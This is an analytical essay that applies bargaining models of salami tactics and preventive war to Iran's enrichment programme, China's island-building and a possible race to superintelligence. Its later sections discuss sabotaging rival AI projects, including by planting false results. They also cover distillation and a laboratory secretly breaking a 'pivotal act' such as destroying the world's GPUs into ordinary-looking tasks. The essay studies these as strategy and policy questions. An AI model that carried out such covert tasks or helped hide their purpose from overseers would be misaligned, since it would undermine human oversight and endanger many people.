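Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, nuclear scientists and military commanders on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 21 June. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities.

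Eight months later his envoy Steve Witkoff said that Iran was about a week away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. The Washington Times (2026) pointed out the contradiction three days before the next war. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were still holding talks. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June halted the large-scale fighting, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* reports that the two sides have since traded strikes and that the nuclear dispute remains unresolved.

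Estimates of the damage differ. Stricker and Dubowitz write in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* that the two rounds of strikes destroyed most of Iran's nuclear assets. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* accepts that strikes can set the programme back but argues that Iran will keep its expertise and probably the key materials. The Congressional Research Service says the effect on Iran's ability to make weapons is unclear.

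These views differ less than they seem to, because they concern different things. Most of the programme's value may lie in the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which has already undergone nearly all the enrichment needed for weapons-grade uranium. Iran has not said what happened to this stock, and inspectors have not been able to visit the bombed sites since June 2025. If the uranium survives and Iran can reach it, the loss of large plants matters much less than it would have in 2006.

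The attacks also made the programme harder to watch. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the bombing began the next day, when inspectors had planned to visit. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In November Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). The four Western governments that pressed Iran to readmit inspectors that month accused it of stonewalling.

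### What did Iran intend?

Israel called its first attack pre-emptive and said Iran was closer than ever to obtaining a nuclear weapon. Iran says its programme is peaceful. US intelligence agencies judged in spring 2025 that Iran had not restarted the weapons programme it was believed to have halted in 2003.

Iran's stock is still hard to explain as a fuel supply, since power reactors don't need uranium enriched to 60 percent. But a government might make it because it wants a bomb, the option of building one quickly, or something to trade for an end to sanctions. The enrichment would look much the same in each case, so inspectors could measure the uranium accurately and still not know what the government would do with it.

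### New land in the South China Sea

China, Vietnam, the Philippines and others claim some or all of the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs and small islands in the South China Sea. In late 2013 Chinese ships began pumping sand onto seven reefs that China already occupied. By the end of 2015 China had added about 3,200 acres of land (13 square kilometres), according to the US Defense Department. It then completed harbours, radar stations and three runways long enough for military aircraft.

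That was about four acres a day on average. To stop the building by force, an opponent would have had to decide that one of those days was worth a war with China. Only China had soldiers on the seven reefs, so it could build there without driving anyone out. Other governments protested, the Philippines took a wider dispute over the sea to an international tribunal, and in October 2015 an American warship sailed close to one of the new islands. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled largely in favour of the Philippines, but China rejected the ruling and kept the islands.

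### Steps too small to fight over

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, illustrated this method with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades about without going deeper. No single move clearly breaks the rule, and soon the parents are calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

States can do the same to one another, because they rarely define exactly what would count as an attack on something they have promised to defend. A government can start with an intrusion too minor to provoke a response and gradually enlarge it. Schelling noted that this sometimes fails. He thought the Soviet Union did it in Cuba for a long time, apparently without realizing how much the United States would tolerate, until the missile crisis of 1962. He suggested that a defender who occasionally reacts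 to a minor intrusion may deter the next one, because the other side can't be sure where the limit is.

Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, analysed the same method as a series of faits accomplis. A fait accompli is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept it or try to reverse it. Maass expects states to use the method when:

- retaliation would be costly for the rival
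- the change would be hard to reverse
- the change is cheap to make
- the rival doesn't expect much more to follow
- the state making the change does expect further gains

China's islands fit most of these conditions. Retaliation risked a war with a nuclear power, and sand costs little compared with a fleet. In September 2015 President Xi Jinping said China did not intend to militarize the islands, which may have made the last steps seem less likely. China later put missiles there. Inkstick's *Beneath the State, Part II*, discussing Maass's work, notes that undoing the construction would take a more aggressive act than the construction itself.

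The rival's choice depends on how many steps it thinks are left. Suppose each step harms the rival by 1 unit and going to war to stop the series would harm it by 20. A rival that expects only one step won't fight. If it expects 50 and a war would prevent all of them, fighting makes sense. But if it realizes that there will be 50 only after 35 have happened, and it can't undo those, a war would do it more harm than the 15 remaining steps.

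### Small gains that bring power

A state that sees a rival's whole series of moves in advance may still not stop it. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states dividing territory, where each gain makes a state more likely to win a later war. Both states know everything about the situation. In each round, one state proposes a new division, and the other accepts it or fights.

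Fearon found that the second state concedes rather than fighting at once, even knowing that every concession will lead to more demands, provided that small gains in territory bring only small gains in power. The first state can then always find a slice small enough that accepting it is no worse for the second state than fighting over it.

In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Let *c* be the cost of war to the second state, measured against the value of the whole territory for one year. Let δ be how much next year's benefits count compared with this year's. The first state then gains

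*c*(1 − δ)²

of the territory each year. If *c* is 2 and δ is 0.9, that is 2 percent a year, so a state that starts with half the territory will have all of it after 25 years. If territory had no effect on power, the first state could demand 20 percent at once, but would then have to stop. The fear of later demands makes the slices smaller without ending the series.

In other versions, where extra territory does little to improve a state's chances in war, the series ends at a rough balance because the weaker side can still defend what it has left. The stronger side tends to take nearly everything when extra territory helps a great deal.

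Fearon's peaceful result may not hold if one step suddenly makes one side much stronger. Gaining a mountain pass or the far bank of a river might do this. The weaker side may fight rather than give up that ground, even if it gave up larger areas peacefully, because the other side can't promise not to use its new advantage.

### Why a fast shift can lead to war

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same difficulty behind several kinds of war. When a weak state will soon be strong, its rival could attack now, while the rival still has the advantage. The weak state can offer generous terms to prevent this, but it would have to deliver some of the benefits later, when it will be strong enough to refuse. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, no offer it can credibly make is as good for the rival as fighting now.

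Powell showed that peaceful bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

State 1 is the rising state and state 2 is its rival. The symbols mean:

- t is the current period, here a year, and t + 1 is the next one.
- δ is how much next year's benefits count compared with this year's.
- B is the value today of everything the two states can divide, now and in future. If each year's benefits are worth 1, B is 1/(1 − δ).
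- M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each state can secure for itself from year t onwards by fighting.

The left side is how much power state 1 gains by waiting a year. The right side is what the two states save by not fighting. War follows if the gain in power is larger than the saving.

Take δ = 0.9, which makes B equal to 10. A war would destroy a fifth of this and give the rest to the winner. State 1 has a 30 percent chance of winning now, so M₁(t) is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 and M₂(t) is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. The saving from peace is 10 − (2.4 + 5.6) = 2. Now compare two ways for state 1's chance to rise from 30 to 80 percent:

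| | All in one year | Five points a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning next year | 80% | 35% |
| M₁(t + 1) | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Left side of the condition | 0.9 × 6.4 − 2.4 = 3.36 | 0.9 × 2.8 − 2.4 = 0.12 |
| Right side | 2 | 2 |
| Result | War | No war |

In the fast case, state 1 can credibly promise its rival at most 4.24, even if it gives up everything in the first year, but the rival can get 5.6 by fighting. In the slow case, state 1 can promise more than 7, so both sides can do better than war. The left side also stays below 2 in each of the following years.

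*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) looks more than one period ahead and shows that slow shifts aren't always safe. Suppose both states care much more about the future, so that δ is 0.99 and B is 100. State 2 can now secure 56 by fighting. In ten years state 1 will be able to secure 64, which is worth about 58 today, so it can promise state 2 no more than about 42. State 2 will fight because of the combined shift over ten years, even though Powell's condition, applied to the first year alone, gives 3.72 on the left and 20 on the right.

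### What rivals respond to

How rivals respond to a series depends partly on its size and speed, and on whether there is a threshold at the end, whether they can see the steps, and whether anyone can reverse them.

| | Iran's enrichment | China's islands |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each step | A few distinct levels | A few acres a day |
| Speed | 15 years to reach 60%, then perhaps a week to weapons grade | About two years for most of the land |
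| Threshold at the end | A nuclear weapon | No clear one |
| Visibility | Good until inspectors lost access | Good, from satellites and aircraft |
| Reversal | Possible for uranium and plants, not for knowledge | Difficult without force |

The most obvious difference is that Iran's programme had a threshold. A few more acres of sand changed the military balance slightly, if at all, but a first nuclear weapon could change it suddenly, as reaching the far bank of the river does in Fearon's model. Iran's last enrichment step would also take the least work, so the amount of work in a step was a poor guide to its danger, and rivals had more reason to worry as the steps got smaller.

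Short final steps also force rivals to decide early. Suppose they need two months to detect a move towards weapons-grade uranium and agree on what to do. If the final step would take Iran a year, they can wait until it begins. If it would take a week, they have to act during an earlier step, when Iran's purpose is still in doubt, or accept that they may be too late. The 2015 agreement made waiting safer by keeping the final step long.

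A series of steps that rivals can see may reassure or alarm them. Inspections showed that Iran was keeping to the nuclear agreement until 2019, and later showed how quickly its stock of enriched uranium was growing. The Soviet Union had needed spies to learn as much about the Manhattan Project. Everybody could see China building its islands in the South China Sea, but this gave nobody an easy way to stop it.

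Rivals can negotiate over a series of steps that can be reversed. Iran could ship uranium abroad or dilute it in return for relief from sanctions, and in 2015 it agreed to do so. China was unlikely to agree to a comparable reversal, which would have meant returning sand to the seabed. This protected its gains from later bargaining, but it also meant that rivals who wanted to prevent the islands had to act while there was still little to see.

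### Where the theory fits badly

Powell's argument concerns a rising state that can't promise restraint. Iran made such a promise in 2015, with inspectors to check it, and the United States was the first to leave the agreement. Iran then had reason to doubt any new American promise of sanctions relief. Powell's theory better fits the limits that were due to expire, since critics of the agreement feared what Iran would do once those limits were gone.

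The timing is also a difficulty, because Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021 but the first large attack came four years later. The growth of its stockpile explains part of the delay. Another reason may be that Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024, which reduced the losses Israel could expect from an attack. This is consistent with Powell's condition, because the smaller the expected losses from war, the less there is to gain by keeping the peace. But it would mean that the opportunity to attack mattered as well as the speed of enrichment.

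The war of 2026 fits less well. Iran's known enrichment plants were already in ruins, and the attackers also wanted to destroy its missiles and change its government, as the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) records. Another mechanism Powell mentions may come closer, in which a state may prefer war if guarding against a threat for ever would cost more than trying to remove it. In his basic model, though, war eliminates one side. Here both sides survived, and Israel and the United States still have to guard against Iran, with less information than before.

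Fearon's and Powell's models also assume that both sides know the odds and how they will change. But nobody outside Iran's government knew whether it had chosen to build a bomb, so rivals may have attacked to prevent a shift in power that was not going to happen. The attacks could also have made an Iranian bomb more likely by persuading the country's leaders that they needed one.

The islands raise a different problem, because it isn't clear how much power they gave China. Ships and aircraft can use them to patrol the sea in peacetime, but missiles could quickly wreck their runways in a war. If the islands barely changed China's chances of winning a war, its rivals gave up little by accepting them, and that would be enough to explain their restraint. Two-state models also leave out the fact that several states shared the loss, while any one that fought would have borne most of the burden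 of fighting.

China had largely stopped adding land to the seven reefs by 2016, before any rival was left with nothing. It kept seven enlarged bases, which others can't easily take away, but it didn't gain undisputed control of the sea around them. Vietnam has since enlarged many of the reefs it holds in the same waters.

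## Deterrence by sabotage and copying: how rivals might answer an AI build-up

A government that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI could try to sabotage the rival's work or copy it. Israel and the United States took the first course when they bombed Iran's enrichment programme, and Vietnam took the second when it enlarged reefs of its own in response to China's island-building. Copying is the better documented response so far, but theorists have given more attention to sabotage, and some think the threat of it could deter a state from trying to dominate the world with AI.

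### The argument for sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy*. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Their argument has five steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless.
2. Its rivals couldn't trust any promise not to do this. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI.
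3. They would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it succeed, even at some risk of war.
4. They would be able to sabotage it, because advanced AI depends on huge data centres, poorly guarded companies and a fragile supply of chips.
5. A state that knows all this will hold back, or agree to develop AI slowly and under inspection.

They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would attack a rival's AI project before it became dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The attacks would start with covert tampering and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres.

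For the threat to work, rivals have to see the project, know when it is nearing a dangerous threshold, be able to disable it, and avoid starting a larger war. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, put rough numbers on the argument for the case where the United States leads:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
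- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months.
- If that happens too, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. They are one person's guesses, but they show how an argument can be unlikely to hold overall even if each step is likely to.

### What would rivals see?

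The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much computing a country has, but not what it is for. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, imagined American officials mistaking China's preparations for a national cloud service for a sudden push towards superintelligence. Officials could also miss a real advance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite photographs.

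Dividing the work makes its purpose harder to recognize. A training run that occupies 100,000 chips for three months is distinctive, but a million short tasks, such as fixing code or analysing an experiment, look like what any software company does with AI. The tasks can also run in many different countries, as the moves in the Towers of Hanoi experiment could have, because the systems doing them only have to exchange finished results.

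A long series of tasks gives spies more time. Their best target is the planner, because the full list of tasks shows their purpose, which no single task would reveal. Similarly, Moscow learned more from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who understood the bomb's design, than from a machinist at Los Alamos.

Spies and analysts also make mistakes, and AI can add to them. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, discusses a case reported by CNN. In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report containing the false claim that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Sailors can check such a claim by searching the ship, but a government that suspects a foreign data centre would have to decide whether to act without looking inside.

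### Where is the threshold?

A red line is a threshold that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's main example is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous AI research, rather than research in which AI assists people.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney replied that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack, like the child in Schelling's example who gradually wades into the water. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) raised the same problem and added that a recursion might happen too fast for rivals to detect and respond to.

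Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most forecasts allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. They also argued that a vague threat can still deter. Nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. But anyone who attacks a power grid knows it is an attack, whereas a manager who approves one more research task may not know that a foreign government sees it as a step towards war.

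Bounded tasks make this red line especially hard to apply. If people approve every task, the research is not fully autonomous, even if they approve everything without reading it. Even if AI does its share of the research almost instantly, the part left to people limits the overall speed:

| Share of research done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as fast |
| 90% | 10 times as fast |
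| 99% | 100 times as fast |

None of these projects has crossed the line, yet research becomes ten times faster when AI's share of it rises from 90 to 99 percent. Iran's last step to weapons-grade uranium was similarly short and important, but inspectors had a standard way to measure enrichment. Even AI companies can only estimate how much of their research AI does.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Rivals could detect these activities more easily, and a limit on total computing would apply to the whole series of tasks however the planner divided it. But everyone would have to wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

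A slow series of AI tasks may also be less likely to provoke an attack, because Powell's condition for war depends on how much power shifts in each period.

### Could sabotage stop the work?

Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could cut off the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. MIRI doubts sabotage would do more than delay a determined rival. The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can restore the last good version of a model after an attack. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis, had also seen tabletop exercises in which the United States and China kept sabotaging each other, which slowed both sides without stopping either.

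Checking each step limits the damage further. Suppose an attacker secretly corrupts the result of task 600 in a series of 1,000. If the check catches it right away, the developer repeats one task, but if nobody notices until task 900, the developer may have to repeat 300. An attacker may therefore achieve more by planting a believable false result than by destroying machines.

The finished parts of a series can also survive an attack. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and someone with access to it can keep a copy elsewhere. The copy would be much easier to hide than Iran's missing uranium, although its owner would still need chips to run it.

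A threat that works may still fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, pointed out that a state that stops its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Let G be what the state gains if it succeeds, p the chance that sabotage stops it, and L any loss from the attack beyond the programme itself. Compared with giving up, continuing is worthwhile on average if

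(1 − p)G > pL.

If the state loses nothing when sabotage succeeds (L is zero), it should continue however small its chance of success. Even if sabotage works 90 percent of the time, L has to be more than a ninth of G, the gain from success, to deter the state. When G is world domination, a ninth of it is a very large loss. Rivals would probably have to threaten things besides the AI project, and MIRI warns that such threats are much more likely to escalate.

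Hendrycks and Khoja replied that sabotage would be useful even against a state that continued its project. It would slow the project and force the state to spend money on protection. A state that ignored repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. They still expect the threat to deter states in practice, but this defence relies on a weaker benefit, because a delay helps only if someone uses the extra time.

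### Keeping the conflict small

Sabotage could itself start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers learned to stop cyberattacks, their rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

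For this reason, supporters of MAIM want states to avoid protecting their AI projects too heavily and to build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. But weak protection also helps criminals and terrorists, and an attack on a remote data centre could still harm people elsewhere if the same machines run both research tasks and a hospital's appointment system.

A long series of limited AI tasks would give both sides time to negotiate and let a rival begin with a mild response. It would also let the rival use salami tactics of its own, with intrusions that are each too small to fight over.

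Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They are right that states don't need a theory to think of sabotage. But a government that deliberately left its data centres open to attack would be taking an extra risk, and it would need good evidence that its rivals were doing the same.

Two of the three RAND critics have proposed alternatives. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes that the United States become more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever the pace of AI development. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. If resilience worked, a state that fell behind would have less to fear and so less reason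 to attack.

### A halt that rivals can check

An AI system that stops after each task might threaten a rival less than one that never stops, but only if the rival knew that the system had stopped and that no copy was doing the next task elsewhere. The rival would also need warning before the work resumed. Diluting Iran's enriched uranium would provide such warning because enriching it again would take time, but a developer can restart an AI system with one command.

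*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines an agreement that could provide some warning. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of computing. A joint body would compare records of chip use with lists of each country's chips and request an inspection if they didn't match. Special hardware might confirm how the chips were used without revealing the details.

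This rule would work better for one large run than for a series of small tasks. A developer could stay within it by doing ten runs just below the limit. It also wouldn't cover research tasks done by an already trained model, because those aren't training runs. The two governments could limit total computing instead, much as the lenders' register limited total debt, but they would then have to monitor far more ordinary activity.

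Daley mainly worries that information that reassures a rival can also help it. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to support a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Inspectors could detect cheating, but they could also spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. A full record of completed AI tasks might similarly show a rival which experiments had worked and let it skip the ones that failed.

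Getting inspections started is also difficult. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected states to obtain them by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat needs a red line that rivals can monitor, which they can't do without inspections. Daley adds that a state expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to give warning. Verified halts are therefore hardest to get when one side thinks its series of tasks will be decisive.

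### Copying by asking questions

A rival can also reduce a lead through distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. For example, developers might send the stronger model a million programming problems, save its solutions, and train their own model to produce similar ones. Many developers use the technique on their own models, and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

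On 8 September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that since at least late 2024 the companies had taken billions of tokens from these models in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. According to the agencies, this was the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

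Distillation is a series of bounded tasks. Suppose a company sends ten million questions through 5,000 accounts over 100 days. Each account asks 20 questions a day, as an ordinary customer might, and each answer may be harmless. The American developer completes every task without learning that it is helping to build a competitor. The agencies say that the Chinese companies spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection.

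The agencies recommend that American companies and cloud providers share what they know about suspicious activity, which would help reveal the whole campaign. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers. That could make copying less useful, but honest customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why.

Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. According to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The number of tokens can't settle this because it doesn't show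 how good the models would have been without them.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how hard it is to tell copying from better algorithms. Arnold used it as an example of progress through better algorithms. The agencies say that DeepSeek used American models to train it, and that the company's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of getting data from those models. Both explanations could be partly right. The agencies also say DeepSeek distilled certain models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025.

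Copying can have military uses too. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. The review found that Chinese military researchers had trained their own systems on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Distillation is hard to prevent while customers can use a model. Sella Nevo, a security researcher at RAND, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that people can use an encryption key 100 million times without giving it away. Nobody knows how to protect a model's abilities as reliably.

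Delaney notes that China has less reason to sabotage American AI if it expects to keep up by following closely or stealing models. A commenter defending MAIM in reply to Wildeford and Delaney suggested that stealing a model's weights could itself count as a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between states. If so, American efforts to stop copying could leave sabotage as China's main alternative. But copying also spreads dangerous abilities, and a rival with too few chips may be unable to fully use what it copies.

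Rivals can distil a model only if they can query it. If a company automates its research with a model it keeps to itself, rivals would have to steal the model, sabotage the work or fall behind. Automated research, the series of tasks most likely to produce a decisive lead, is therefore also among the hardest to copy.

### The effect of planning to act alone

A developer's intentions can change how rivals behave before it acts. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argued that a laboratory known to be planning to destroy the world's GPUs would frighten other laboratories, which might rush to carry out a pivotal act of their own first in case it destroyed the world by mistake. The laboratory would also need staff willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its chief executive might then worry that an employee would leave with a copy of the AI and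 use it against the company.

Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act is enough also serves as a reply to Critch. If Yudkowsky is right, the hostility Critch describes is a real drawback, but the danger may leave no alternative.

Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose five developers each independently have a 10 percent chance per year of destroying the world, and a sixth needs two years to prepare an act that would certainly stop them. The world has a 35 percent chance of surviving that long (0.9¹⁰). If news of the plan makes the five developers hurry, and each one's yearly risk rises to 15 percent, the chance falls to 20 percent, which supports Critch. But if nobody acts and the risk stays at 10 percent, the world has only a 0.5 percent chance of surviving ten years (0.9⁵⁰), which supports Yudkowsky.

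If the states and companies in Critch's pivotal process reduced each developer's risk to 1 percent a year, which he didn't claim they would, the chance of surviving ten years would be about 61 percent.

A laboratory might try to avoid rivals' hostility by dividing its pivotal act into ordinary tasks and telling nobody. This would work only while the plan stayed secret. Rivals who discovered it after two years would probably be more frightened than if the laboratory had announced it at the start, and they would have less time to respond.
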